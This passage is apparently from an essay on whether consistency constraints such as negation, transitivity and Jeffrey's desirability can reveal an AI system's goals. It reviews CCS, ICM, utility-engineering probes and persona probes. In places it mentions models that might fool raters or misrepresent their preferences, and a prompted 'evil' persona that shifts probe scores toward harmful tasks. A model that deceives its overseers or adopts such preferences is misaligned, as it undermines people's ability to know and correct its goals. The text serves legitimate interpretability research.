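The last column of the table reverses the sign of every value in the "wants the job" column. This turns 1.6 − 1.6 = 0 into −1.6 + 1.6 = 0, so the rule can't distinguish an applicant who wants the job from one who wants to be rejected. It also couldn't distinguish a system that wants to protect its users from one that wants to harm them.

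### Why "and" does not reveal the direction

The designers of CCS proposed a conjunction test for detecting reversed answers. It works because whether A and B are each true determines whether "A and B" is true. There is no such rule for desirability, because how desirable A and B are separately doesn't determine how desirable it would be to have both.

A patient may have taken medicine A, medicine B, both or neither, each with probability 1/4. In one version of the example the medicines' benefits add up, and in the other the medicines interact badly.

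| | Both | Only A | Only B | Neither | Des(A) | Des(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits add up | 8 | 0 | 0 | −8 | 4 | 4 |
| Bad interaction | −2 | 10 | 10 | −18 | 4 | 4 |

Learning that the patient has taken A is equally good news in both cases, and so is learning that she has taken B. But learning that she has taken both is good news in one case and bad news in the other. A researcher who sorted these statements into two groups, desirable and undesirable, couldn't tell which group was which from the position of "A and B", because it could fall into either group under either labelling.

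Jeffrey's equation does constrain "or" statements. If A and B are incompatible, Des(A or B) must lie between Des(A) and Des(B), or equal them if they tie. But this doesn't reveal the direction either, because the negative of an average is the average of the negatives, so the constraint still holds if every desirability changes sign.

Williams rejected a comparable rule for "ought", which would let someone infer from "I ought to do a" and "I ought to do b" that she ought to do both. Beirlaen, in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, thinks Williams went too far and proposes restricting the rule by the principle that "ought" implies "can". Even a restricted rule would be implausible for desire, because the patient may have good reason to want each medicine without wanting the combination, even though taking both is possible.

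### Desire as belief about the good

If desiring something were just believing that it would be good, the negation rule for belief would be much more useful for finding desires. "The offer would be good" and "the offer would not be good" are a statement and its negation, so their probabilities should sum to 1. A researcher could turn them into a contrast pair and use a method such as CCS, despite its limitations, to look for desires as she would for any other beliefs. Someone could still want both A and not-A, since she might think that each would be good.

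David Lewis, in *Desire as belief* (1988, reprinted in 1999), considers a case that seems to support this view. A philosophy department must choose between two candidates. Neiss is your old friend, affable and fair-minded, while Meane is the opposite but slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane because you believe that hiring him would be good, all things considered. Your belief appears to have moved you to act against your desires.

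Lewis held instead that desires are what move people, a view usually associated with David Hume. He replied that you have a "warm" desire for Neiss's company and a "cold" desire to hire the best candidate. You feel no enthusiasm about fulfilling the cold desire, but it can still move you to act.

He then turned his opponent's view into an equation. On a scale from 0 to 1, a rational agent's desire for A should always equal her probability that A is good:

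Des(A) = P(A is good)

Lewis thought that he could prove this impossible. His sequel, *Desire as belief II* (1996), contains a simpler argument than the original, which Bradley and Stefánsson reconstruct roughly as follows:

1. If the equation is a requirement of rationality, it must still hold after the agent learns something new, including A itself.
2. Learning that A is true doesn't change how desirable A is. This assumption is called Invariance.
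3. So learning A can't change the probability that A is good. In other words, the two must be independent.
4. But they won't remain independent if the agent learns certain other things and updates her beliefs by the standard rules of probability.

To see how the last step works, let A be "Neiss gets the job". Suppose A and "A is good" are independent and each have probability 1/2, so the four combinations of true and false have probability 1/4 each. A reliable informant then reveals that at least one of the two statements is true. This rules out the combination in which both are false and leaves the other three with probability 1/3 each.

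"A is good" is true in two of the three combinations, so its probability is now 2/3. But given that Neiss gets the job, the probability that A is good is still 1/2, because only two combinations remain and they are equally likely. By steps 1 and 2, the desirability of A would have to equal both numbers. Hájek and Pettit add that requiring only near-equality doesn't help, because the gap can be large.

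### Replies to Lewis

Bradley and Stefánsson reject step 2. In Jeffrey's theory, once the applicant knows she has the job, P(offer) is 1 and the negation rule becomes 1 × Des(offer) = 0, so the desirability of the offer falls from 8 to 0, which violates Invariance. They find the same idea in Plato's *Symposium*, where Socrates claims that people desire only what they lack.

Schwarz thinks this dispute is only about scales. One can reset the tautology's value to 0 after each new piece of information, or keep the values of the worlds fixed. With fixed values, the offer is still worth 8 after the applicant learns of it, and the tautology's value rises to 8. Invariance then follows from Jeffrey's averaging equation. Schwarz thinks neither choice is the correct one.

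Schwarz seems to be right about desirability on its own, but the scale matters when someone equates a desirability with a probability. With fixed values, Lewis's argument still works. If the tautology's value is reset each time, desire-as-belief survives but has an odd consequence. When the applicant learns she has the job, her confidence that the offer is good must become whatever value the scale gives a tautology, even if she has learned nothing else about the job. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that only the numbers shift, while the ranking of worlds from worse to better can stay the same. But then "good" means something closer to "better than expected".

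They don't accept Lewis's equation either, because it doesn't allow for degrees of goodness. Suppose you are sailing with your friends Ann and Bob when both fall overboard. Your probability that saving Ann would be good is 0.9, and the same goes for Bob. Saving both seems about twice as desirable as saving one, so the equation would require a probability of 1.8 that saving both would be good, which is impossible. If six friends fell overboard and you cared equally about each, your probability that saving any particular one would be good couldn't exceed 1/6.

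Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, proposes a version that avoids this problem. A rational person should desire something to the degree that she expects good from it:

Des(A) = the sum, over all levels of goodness i, of i × P(the world is good to degree i | A)

If one rescue is worth 10 and two are worth 20, you can be certain that saving Ann would be good and still have a desire twice as strong to save both her and someone else. Broome argues that people on both sides of the dispute over motivation should accept this.

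Broome's equation is probably the best form of the contrary view, but it doesn't help identify a goal. Bradley and Stefánsson show that it follows from Jeffrey's equation once one groups the worlds by how good they are, so it allows everything that Jeffrey's equation allows. The numbers from the dice rolls satisfy it if one calls them degrees of goodness, and so do the reversed values.

It also brings back a problem with changing beliefs. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that, for the equation to still hold after the agent learns something, the worlds that count as "good to degree 8" must change as the agent's desirabilities change. Hájek and Pettit defend the related view that the meaning of "A is good" depends partly on the agent's state of mind. Lewis had anticipated this reply and called it "too easy". If one may choose a new statement for each state of mind, some statement's probability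 will nearly always happen to match the desire.

That is a serious obstacle for someone who wants to find a system's desires, because she would have to know them before she could write the statement that is supposed to reveal them. It may not trouble a philosopher who only wants to show that desire-as-belief is coherent.

Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, argues that Lewis's proof relies on an assumption that Lewis's own principles show to be false. Byrne and Hájek, in *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory* (1997), prove a stronger version of Lewis's result but also describe several ways to escape it, including the reply that it applies only to hyper-idealised rational agents. No existing AI system is such an agent, so even if Lewis was right about perfectly rational agents, a particular system's desires might still closely track its beliefs about what is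 good.

### Believing something good without being moved by it

Someone would have to check whether they do, because neither Broome's equation nor Lewis's describes how actual agents behave. Bradley and Stefánsson treat both equations as claims about what rationality requires, and point out that everyday experience would refute them as claims about ordinary people. For example, a smoker can be certain that quitting would be good and have little desire to quit.

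Some philosophers, including Sinhababu (2008) in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, hold that beliefs never lead to action without a desire. If they are right, a complete list of a system's beliefs about what is good would leave out the desires that move it to act. Their opponents think some beliefs can motivate action on their own, but they would still need to know which of a system's beliefs do.

The gap could be especially wide in a language model, which may represent what people call good only because this helps it predict their writing. A probe for "this would be good" might therefore detect the model's knowledge of common moral opinion. The same doubt applies to the probes that Sadiekh and colleagues trained to separate harmful statements from safe ones, since a system needs to recognise harm either to prevent it or to cause it.

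The meaning of "good" in the contrast pair is also unclear. It could mean morally good, but a system could hold all the correct moral beliefs and be indifferent to them. It could instead mean that the outcome would satisfy the system's own desires, but then the probe would find at most what the system believes about its desires, and those beliefs could be wrong.

A researcher could use the method of the Othello experiment to test whether such a belief affects a system's actions. She would edit the activations so that a different option registered as good, and check whether the system chose that option. If its choices followed the edits, that would be evidence that the belief plays the role of a desire. That evidence would come from the system's behavior, since the negation rule would only have identified a candidate signal to edit.

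## What transitivity rules out and what it leaves

The negation rule for preference applies to each comparison separately. Someone who prefers tea to coffee can't also prefer coffee to tea, but the rule doesn't limit how she compares either with cocoa. Transitivity links the comparisons, so it can exclude combinations that the negation rule allows.

### From comparisons to a ranking

Decision theorists usually start from one relation, "at least as good as". An agent strictly prefers B to A if she finds B at least as good as A but doesn't find A at least as good as B. She is indifferent if she finds each at least as good as the other. This makes strict preference asymmetric, so the negation rule for preference holds by definition.

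According to the ordinal representation theorem (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), a utility function can represent an agent's preferences over a finite set of outcomes if and only if those preferences are transitive and complete. Preferences are complete if the agent can compare any two outcomes.

One way to build the function is to count, for each outcome, how many outcomes it is at least as good as, including itself. If the automated travel agent ranks Amsterdam below Bangkok and Bangkok below Cardiff, the cities score 1, 2 and 3. If its preferences go in a circle, each city is at least as good as itself and one other, so all three score 2, which would wrongly represent the system as indifferent between them. No other scores could represent circular preferences either, because the first would have to be larger than the second, the second larger than the third, and the third larger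 than the first.

Ordinal utilities only give the order of outcomes, so their averages mean nothing. Suppose one pair of outcomes has utilities 2 and 4, which average 3, and another has utilities 0 and 5, which average 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the ranking of the four outcomes the same, but it raises the second pair's average to 5, so that pair now has the higher average.

### Counting the rankings that pass

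Suppose a system chooses between every pair of n outcomes, and each choice reflects a strict preference. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, with two possible choices for each. A transitive set of choices is equivalent to a ranking of the outcomes, and n outcomes have n! rankings (n × (n − 1) × … × 1).

| Outcomes | Pairs | Possible patterns | Transitive patterns | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
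| 3 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 10 | 1,024 | 120 | about 12% |
| 10 | 45 | about 35 trillion | 3,628,800 | about 1 in 10 million |

With three outcomes, the only patterns of choices that violate transitivity are the two circles, one in each direction, but with ten outcomes almost all patterns violate it. A system that answered all 45 pairwise questions transitively would almost certainly not be choosing at random, so transitivity is a demanding test of whether the choices come from some ranking.

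Transitivity is a poor test of which ranking a system has. As the number of outcomes rises from three to ten, the number of rankings that pass grows from 6 to more than 3 million, even though they make up a shrinking share of all possible sets of pairwise preferences. The exact reverse of any ranking that passes also passes. Learning one preference halves the number of candidates, which leaves 60 with five outcomes. If the system can also be indifferent between outcomes, the number of possible orderings of three outcomes rises from 6 to 13. One of these ties all three, so a system with no preference among them also passes.

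Transitivity does make each known preference more informative. Temkin, who has spent decades questioning transitivity, gives the example in *Rethinking the Good* (2014) of someone choosing among seven cars. She test-drives two, discards the worse one, compares the winner with the next car, and finds the best after six comparisons, although there are 21 pairs. This is safe only if no discarded car can be better than the eventual winner, which transitivity guarantees. Transitivity also makes seven well-chosen comparisons, rather than all ten, enough to rank five outcomes completely. But someone looking for a system's goals would still have to get those seven answers from something other than transitivity.

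### Why a capable agent might be transitive

The best-known argument that preferences ought to be transitive is the money pump. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, tells a version set in 1955. A professor has three possible contracts:

- A: full professor at $5,000
- B: associate professor at $5,500
- C: assistant professor at $6,000

She prefers A to B and B to C, because the extra prestige is worth $500 to her. But she prefers C to A, because $1,000 is too much to give up. She holds A, and the dean offers to swap it for C for $20, which she pays. She then pays $20 to swap C for B and another $20 to swap B for A. She now has her original contract and is $60 poorer, and the dean can offer the same trades again.

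As Gustafsson acknowledges, this version fails if the professor knows the dean's whole plan. She can then see that taking B will lead her to pay for A. She prefers C to having A and less money, so she stops at C.

Gustafsson therefore uses a different sequence of offers. The professor again holds A and knows in advance what is coming. The dean makes three offers in turn, and accepting any of them ends the negotiation:

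1. Pay a small fee and keep A.
2. Swap A for B.
3. Swap A for C.

She reasons backwards from the last of the three offers, which she would accept because she prefers C to A. Refusing the second offer would therefore get her C, and she prefers B to C, so she would accept B. Refusing the first offer would then get her B. She prefers A to B by enough to cover a small fee, so looking ahead leads her to pay at once for a contract she could have kept for free by refusing all three offers.

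This is a reason to expect circular preferences to cost an agent money, but only if the agent meets such offers. It also doesn't help us choose among transitive rankings. None of the six rankings of A, B and C would lead the professor to pay for what she already has, so reversing her "true" ranking would not make her any easier for the dean to exploit.

### Preferences with gaps

Completeness is harder to defend. A system that has to pick something satisfies it automatically if preferences are nothing more than choices, but a forced choice may be arbitrary. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) distinguishes indifference from a preferential gap, in which the agent finds neither option at least as good as the other.

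A small improvement can distinguish indifference from a preferential gap. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will choose either pot once it contains $11. Suppose she must instead choose between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. Adding a dollar to the egg may not make her prefer it to the album, in which case she has a preferential gap between them.

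An observer who mistakes gaps in her preferences for ties will see violations of transitivity that aren't there. He will record that the egg with a dollar ties with the album and that the album ties with the plain egg. By transitivity the two eggs should then tie, but she prefers the one with the dollar. Her actual preferences are consistent with three complete rankings, which place the album above both eggs, between them or below both, but she doesn't hold any of these rankings.

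There is a money pump for gaps too. The owner of the egg doesn't prefer it to the album, so she may trade it for the album. She doesn't prefer the album to the same egg with a scratch on it, so she may then trade the album for the scratched egg, which is worse than the egg she started with. Thornley points out that, unlike the professor's, her preferences never force her to make these trades. She can avoid the loss by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. After giving up the intact egg, she keeps the album, which doesn't go against any of her preferences.

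Thornley disputes a common claim in AI safety, that mathematical theorems show advanced systems must act as if maximising average utility or else pursue strategies that are worse by their own standards. He argues that no such theorem exists, because the theorems people cite either aren't about bad strategies, apply only to beliefs, or assume completeness. He adds that Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms also assume completeness. That is true of Gustafsson's argument for full transitivity, which covers chains that include indifference. But Gustafsson's argument against circles of strict preference, such as the professor's, doesn't need that assumption, because she prefers one contract to the other in every pair.

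The main reply is that a system with gaps would have reason to close them. *Why Not Subagents?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, models such a system as a committee whose members each have a complete ranking and can make contracts with one another. Suppose there are two members. One ranks the album first, the other ranks it last, and both prefer the egg with a dollar to the plain egg. Half the time, the system starts with the plain egg and can trade it for the album. The other half, it starts with the album and can trade it for the egg with a dollar.

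If each member can veto any trade, one blocks the first trade and the other blocks the second. The system then ends up with the plain egg or the album, each half the time. If they agree in advance to allow both trades, it ends up with the album or the egg with a dollar, each half the time. The chance of getting the album is unchanged and the egg comes with a dollar, so both members gain. The system now acts as if it ranked the egg with a dollar first, the album second and the plain egg last.

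In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley agrees that a committee that vetoes trades one at a time will sometimes do worse than it could, but objects that this is only one way of deciding with incomplete preferences. He seems to be right that the argument depends on the committee deciding this way. A system that compared whole plans could accept both trades here and still have no settled view of the album elsewhere. Even if the reply succeeds, the ranking that results from a contract depends partly on which trades the members expected and how they bargained. Someone who discovered that ranking would learn how the committee compromised, but might still not know what either member wanted.

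### Describing the circle away

So far, "A" has meant the same thing whatever it was compared with. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) discusses John Broome's example of Maurice, which shows what happens when it doesn't. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home when he could have gone to the mountains would be cowardly.

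These preferences go in a circle, but Maurice doesn't seem irrational. The usual response is to divide "home" into two outcomes, home with cowardice and home without it. His ranking is then home without cowardice, Rome, mountaineering, home with cowardice, which is no longer circular.

Filipović contrasts Maurice with Herb, who only wants a good return on his investments. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault and Renault to Volkswagen, but hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is available. His preferences look foolish, but the same method works for them. "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" goes at the top of his ranking and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" at the bottom.

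It works for any preferences whatsoever. Divide each of three outcomes according to what it was offered against, and there are six:

- A offered against B, and B offered against A
- A offered against C, and C offered against A
- B offered against C, and C offered against B

No outcome now appears in more than one of the agent's three choices. Transitivity only constrains choices that share an outcome, so it allows all eight patterns of choice, including the two circular ones. With five outcomes, it allows all 1,024 patterns instead of 120.

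Transitivity still applies to the six new outcomes, but of the 15 pairs among them, only the three listed above are possible choices. Maurice can't choose between mountaineering and "home when the alternative is Rome", because once mountaineering is available, the alternative to home isn't Rome. Filipović says James Dreier proposed testing transitivity on such hypothetical preferences, which people might discover by imagining the situation. Filipović replies that Herb could have all the hypothetical preferences he needs without his actual choices looking any more sensible. An observer who has only a system's choices couldn't apply the test.

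Redescribing the outcomes also offers a way out of the money pump. The professor could say that she prefers A with a small fee to B, but not when she could have kept A for free. Gustafsson replies that if any description were allowed, no sequence of choices could count as irrational. He treats two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between them, and he argues that rationality requires this in her case.

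### Who decides which differences count

Broome proposes a similar limit, under which two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. So Maurice may divide "home" in two if cowardice makes staying there worse, but Herb may not divide "Fiat" if the presence of Volkswagen makes no difference to how good the Fiat shares are.

*Can a Humean be moderate?* (Broome, 1993) examines the view, associated with Hume, that no preference is irrational in itself. The extreme version stops there, while the moderate version adds that certain combinations of preferences are irrational. Broome argues that defenders of the moderate version must also judge what people may rationally care about, which the view was supposed to avoid. Transitivity excludes nothing unless they count some outcomes as the same for the purposes of preference, and that means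 saying that nobody may rationally prefer one of those outcomes to another.

Temkin challenges transitivity by asking people to compare a severe pain with a slightly milder one that lasts several times as long. Nearly everyone prefers the shorter pain. Repeating that step leads from two years of torture to one extra mosquito bite a month over a very long life. Transitivity then implies that the torture is better than the bites, which by Temkin's estimate over 95% of the people he has asked reject. He concludes that people must give up either transitivity or one of these two judgements, which they find very hard to doubt, but he doesn't claim that the case refutes transitivity.

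Broome holds that transitivity is part of what "better than" means. Temkin replies that whether "better than" is transitive depends on what goodness is like. If how good an outcome is depends only on its own features, we can give each outcome a score, and ranking by score is transitive. If different considerations matter in different comparisons, as they seem to with torture and mosquito bites, we have no reason to expect transitivity.

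Voorhoeve (2013), in *Vaulting Intuition*, answers Temkin by redescribing the outcomes. In his simplified case, many people would save 10,000 from a considerable impairment rather than save one young person's life, and would save several billion from a very slight impairment rather than save the 10,000. But they would save the one life rather than prevent the slight impairments. Voorhoeve suggests that a minor complaint has no claim to attention when a life is at stake. Preventing the slight impairments is then two different outcomes, ranked top if no one has to die for it and bottom if someone does, like Maurice's two ways of staying at home.

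Temkin anticipated this move and thinks it abandons what made transitivity useful, because one can no longer describe each option independently of the others and find the best by comparing them in pairs. Voorhoeve responds that the main point of transitivity is to avoid cases where every available option is worse than some other, and that his ranking still avoids them. Handfield, in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, thinks Voorhoeve's redescription begs the question against Temkin. Handfield prefers to keep the outcomes as they are and require transitivity only among comparisons made with the same set of options available.

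Handfield's version of transitivity may be enough for a theory of value, but it excludes very little when the evidence is a series of pairwise choices. Choices between A and B, B and C, and A and C involve three different sets of options, so his requirement doesn't apply across them.

Filipović thinks every attempt to limit redescription faces the same dilemma. If the differences that count are the ones the agent cares about, Herb's preferences satisfy transitivity, because the presence of Volkswagen matters to him. Otherwise, limiting redescription requires a view about which concerns are legitimate, which consistency can't provide. Filipović suggests that we stop redescribing outcomes and accept that transitivity is a requirement in some areas of life and not in others. Deciding which areas those are also requires a judgement.

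Someone studying an AI system has to judge what the system could plausibly want. Suppose a language model picks Cardiff over Amsterdam when the question lists Cardiff first, and Amsterdam over Cardiff when it lists Amsterdam first. A researcher who counts cycles in the model's choices will probably treat the order as a source of error and average over it. She could instead treat "Cardiff, listed first" as a separate outcome, in which case the model consistently prefers whatever comes first. She would reject that description because being listed first is an unlikely thing to want. That is a sensible assumption about the model's goals, but she has to make it before she can use transitivity to learn anything about them.

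## Searching a network's activations for a consistent ranking

CCS searches a network's activations for a signal that obeys the negation rule. A counterpart for preferences would search for a signal that ranks outcomes without cycles. A researcher studying the automated travel agent could run the network on a short text about each destination, record the activations, and train a probe with a loss that penalises circular preferences.

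The next two subsections show that such a loss can't pick out the ranking the travel agent actually has. The derivation is new, but it needs only simple algebra.

### Scoring outcomes one at a time

The simplest version uses a linear probe, which scores each outcome x with u(x), a weighted sum of the network's activations for x. Outcome A ranks above outcome B when u(A) > u(B). Any ranking by score is asymmetric and transitive, so a loss that penalised violations of these properties would be zero for every linear probe, including one with random weights.

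Suppose the network has only two activations, with values of 1 and 3 for Amsterdam, 2 and 1 for Bangkok, and 4 and 2 for Cardiff. Six choices of weights give these scores:

| Weights | Amsterdam | Bangkok | Cardiff | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | Cardiff, Bangkok, Amsterdam |
| −1, 0 | −1 | −2 | −4 | Amsterdam, Bangkok, Cardiff |
| 0, 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | Amsterdam, Cardiff, Bangkok |
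| 0, −1 | −3 | −1 | −2 | Bangkok, Cardiff, Amsterdam |
| 1, 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | Cardiff, Amsterdam, Bangkok |
| −1, −1 | −4 | −3 | −6 | Bangkok, Amsterdam, Cardiff |

These are all the possible rankings of three cities without ties, and each has a loss of zero. In general, a linear probe that reads at least n − 1 activations can produce any ranking of n outcomes, unless the outcomes' activations line up in a special way. A language model has thousands of activations in each layer, so a probe could usually produce any ranking of a few hundred outcomes.

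CCS also has a confidence loss, which we can copy by turning the scores into probabilities. We set the probability that A ranks above B to σ(u(A) − u(B)), where σ is the sigmoid function. Since σ(d) + σ(−d) = 1 for any number d, the probabilities for "A above B" and "B above A" always sum to 1. The consistency loss is therefore always zero, and only the confidence loss affects training.

Multiplying all the weights by 10 makes every difference between scores ten times larger, so large enough weights can bring the confidence loss of any probe that avoids ties arbitrarily close to zero. If the researcher fixes the overall size of the weights, the loss tends to be lower for directions along which the outcomes lie far apart. PCA picks out roughly the same directions, because it maximises the variance of the scores, which is half the average squared difference between the scores of two randomly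 drawn outcomes.

The search would tend to find whatever varies most among the texts. CCS is partly protected from this because the two halves of a contrast pair differ only in the answer. But Amsterdam and Cardiff differ in price, climate, population and much else, and the travel agent's preference may be a small part of the difference between the network's activations for the two cities.

### Scoring comparisons

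The probe could instead read whole comparisons, such as "Cardiff is better than Amsterdam". Let p(A,B) be its output for "A is better than B". Asymmetry then gives the loss

[p(A,B) − (1 − p(B,A))]²

which is the consistency loss of CCS, with the reversed comparison in place of the negation. The probe scores each sentence separately, so it could now accept three comparisons that form a circle. We can add a penalty for that:

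circle loss = p(A,B) × p(B,C) × p(C,A) + p(A,C) × p(C,B) × p(B,A)

A probe that outputs 1 for all three comparisons in a circle has a circle loss of 1. Now suppose a probe outputs 1 for every sentence that matches some chosen ranking and 0 for every sentence that doesn't. One of p(A,B) and p(B,A) is 1 and the other is 0, so the asymmetry and confidence losses are both zero. The three comparisons in a circle can't all match a ranking, so each product in the circle loss contains at least one 0. The total loss is therefore zero for all six rankings of the travel agent's destinations.

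Like the theorems Farquhar and colleagues proved about CCS, this result is about which probes could exist. Training might still find the right ranking if the system's preferences stand out in the activations when it reads the sentences. Researchers have tried to make the ranking they are looking for stand out by naming it.

### Contrast-Consistent Ranking

In *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models*, Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues (2023) built both kinds of probe to recover rankings that a model has learned, such as countries by size, adjectives by intensity or product reviews by how favourable they are. They trained their comparison probe with the ordinary CCS loss on questions about whether one item exceeds another, with "Yes" or "No" added.

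Their other probes score items one at a time, from texts such as "The size of China is" followed by a blank. One of the losses asks for a gap of at least m between any two scores, with m set at 0.2. It is the smaller of two penalties, one for each order the items could come in:

max(0, u(A) − u(B) + m) and max(0, u(B) − u(A) + m)

The smaller of the two always equals max(0, m − |u(A) − u(B)|), so it depends only on how far apart the scores are. With m = 0.2, scores of 0.9 and 0.3 have a loss of 0 in either order, while two scores of 0.5 have a loss of 0.2. The loss that worked best on average compares the distances among three items, and reversing all the scores leaves those distances unchanged. Stoehr and colleagues also designed a loss that covers a whole list and pushes each item towards a rank of its own, because separate comparisons can form circles, such as A above B, B above C and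 C above A.

On two small models, with 100 million and 124 million parameters, the probes ranked items better than the models did when asked directly. The advantage was smaller on a 7-billion-parameter model. These results are now mostly of historical interest, but how Stoehr and colleagues scored the probes still matters for identifying goals. They treated a ranking and its reverse as the same answer and kept whichever direction scored better.

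They argue that this is a minor limitation because a person can look at the finished ranking and see which end is which. That works for ranking countries by size, since anyone who sees Russia at one end and Luxembourg at the other knows which end is "large". To do the same for a system's goals, the person would already have to know which outcomes the system wants.

The prompts also name the quantity to rank by. To complete "The size of China is", a network has to represent something about China's size, so size probably stands out in the activations at that point. If the prompt were just "China", the most prominent difference between countries might be population, wealth or distance from the United States.

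### Internal Coherence Maximization

A later method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), relies much less on consistency. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced ICM, which uses a model's predictions instead of its activations. It searches for labels that the model can easily predict from one another. In one task, each example contains a user's request, two responses and the claim that the first response is more helpful and harmless than the second. ICM labels the claim true or false.

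ICM gives a set of labels the score

α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

where α is a constant, initially 50. The probabilities come from showing the model the other labelled examples and asking it to label the remaining one. For comparisons, the only contradiction that counts is labelling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true, or both as false. Transitivity plays no part, and with only two responses to each request it would have nothing to exclude.

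The search goes as follows:

1. Label a few examples at random, typically eight.
2. Choose another example and give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the existing ones.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent ways of labelling the two examples and keep the one with the best score.
4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, keep the change only with some probability, which is lower for larger drops and shrinks as the search goes on.

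Wen and colleagues added the third step because maximising the score alone still left many contradictions. This isn't surprising with α at 50, because raising the probability of a single label from 0.5 to 0.9 adds about 29 to the score, while a contradiction subtracts only a point or two.

Models fine-tuned on the resulting labels reached 68.0% accuracy on the helpfulness task, compared with 65.5% after training on ordinary human labels and 53.0% for CCS. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, they reached 90.9%, compared with 92.0% after training on the correct answers and 63.0% for CCS. Wen and colleagues also used a variant of ICM to label 5,000 comparisons for training an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Another Anthropic reward model gave this assistant the same average score as one trained with human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower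 scores on mathematics and coding.

The researchers then removed the consistency rule. This made the results only moderately worse on TruthfulQA. On the helpfulness task, the search nearly always collapsed into giving every claim the same label, which makes each label easy to predict from the rest. Across tasks, the best runs were often as good without the rule, but the results varied more because more runs collapsed. Wen and colleagues conclude that mutual predictability accounts for most of ICM's success.

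In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue for training language models to give consistent answers to related questions. They also see a need for something besides consistency, so they add an objective based on correct answers or rewards to prevent trivial solutions. Someone looking for a system's goals has no correct answers to use in such an objective.

### A concept named in the prompt

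Mutual predictability does give ICM one thing that CCS lacks, which is a direction. An example from Wen and colleagues uses four claims:

- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

The consistency rule allows four ways of labelling these claims, including one that gets both comparisons backwards. ICM scores the correct labelling higher because the model has learned what "harmless" means and assigns those labels a higher probability. In a test on TruthfulQA, starting with entirely wrong labels reduced accuracy only moderately.

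The method depends on the meaning of the prompt, which also limits it. Wen and colleagues used the same rule about "A above B" and "B above A" in a task where the model had to judge which of two blog posts was more likely to be by a man, and ICM reached 79.7% accuracy. The rule applies equally to rankings by helpfulness and by the author's gender, so which ranking ICM found depended on the question in the prompt.

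In another experiment, the researchers pretended to like poems about the sun. In each pair, they counted the poem containing the word "sun" as better, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance. This shows that ICM looks for answers that fit the model's interpretation of the question, which might have little to do with a hidden goal. It doesn't prove that ICM would miss a preference of the model's own, since the model was never told about the researchers' pretended preference.

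A researcher could try asking about the goal directly, with claims such as "You want A more than B". ICM would then look for labels that fit how the model represents what "you" want. But Wen and colleagues mostly ran ICM on pretrained models, which have learned to continue text by many kinds of writers and have not yet been trained as assistants, so "you" could refer to almost anyone.

### Whose preference a probe finds

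Training a probe on labelled preferences removes the ambiguity about direction, but the probe then learns the preferences of whoever supplied the labels. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) describes probes trained on pairs of responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. For each pair, the researchers subtracted the rejected response's activations from the chosen one's and labelled the difference 1. They then reversed its sign and labelled that 0, which builds asymmetry into the training data. A probe that does well on this task shows that the network distinguishes what raters like from what they don't, which a model would need to do whether it wanted to please its raters or fool them.

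In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) took the labels from the models themselves. They asked each model to choose between two described outcomes at a time, with outcomes such as receiving a pet parrot, and fitted a utility for each outcome to the choices. They then trained linear probes to predict those utilities from the model's activations for a single outcome. The probes predicted choices more accurately in larger models, and in large models they were nearly as accurate as the utilities fitted directly to the choices.

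This is good evidence that activations for an outcome contain information about how the model will later rank it. The model's choices were consistent enough to summarise with one number per outcome, but the probe's direction came from training on the choices themselves. If a model's answers misrepresent what it would do, a probe trained on them will too. Such a probe might also be detecting a descriptive feature, such as the topic, that correlates with the model's choices.

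In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) examined both the second possibility and whose preferences a probe finds. They had two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, choose which of two tasks to carry out. They used these choices to fit utilities for thousands of tasks, then trained a linear probe to predict the utilities. On Gemma, the predictions correlated at 0.87 with the utilities of new tasks, and at 0.83 when the tasks came from topics left out of training. A similar probe on a separate network that only encodes the content of text did worse.

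They also edited Gemma's activations, adding the probe's direction to the activations on one task's text and subtracting it from those on the other's. The chance that Gemma chose the first task ranged from about 1% to about 99%, depending on the sign and strength of the edit, while a random direction had no effect. The same kind of edit didn't have a comparable effect on Qwen. In Gemma, at least, the signal affects what the system does, which a consistency loss can't establish.

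The researchers then told Gemma to play an evil character who enjoys cruelty. By default, the probe scored harmless tasks an average of 4.52 higher than harmful ones. With the evil character, it scored the harmful tasks 1.15 higher. The equivalent probe on the text-encoding network still scored the harmless tasks higher. Qwen's scores moved towards zero without reversing.

So on Gemma the probe seems to detect what the current character prefers. This resembles the earlier problem with Alice, whose opinions CCS probes sometimes tracked instead of the truth, although here the character is the one making the choices. The probe trained on the default assistant partly predicted the preferences of six other characters that Gemma was prompted to play. Editing activations along the probe's direction changed the choices of all six, and the same edit made the evil character more evil in open-ended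 conversation.

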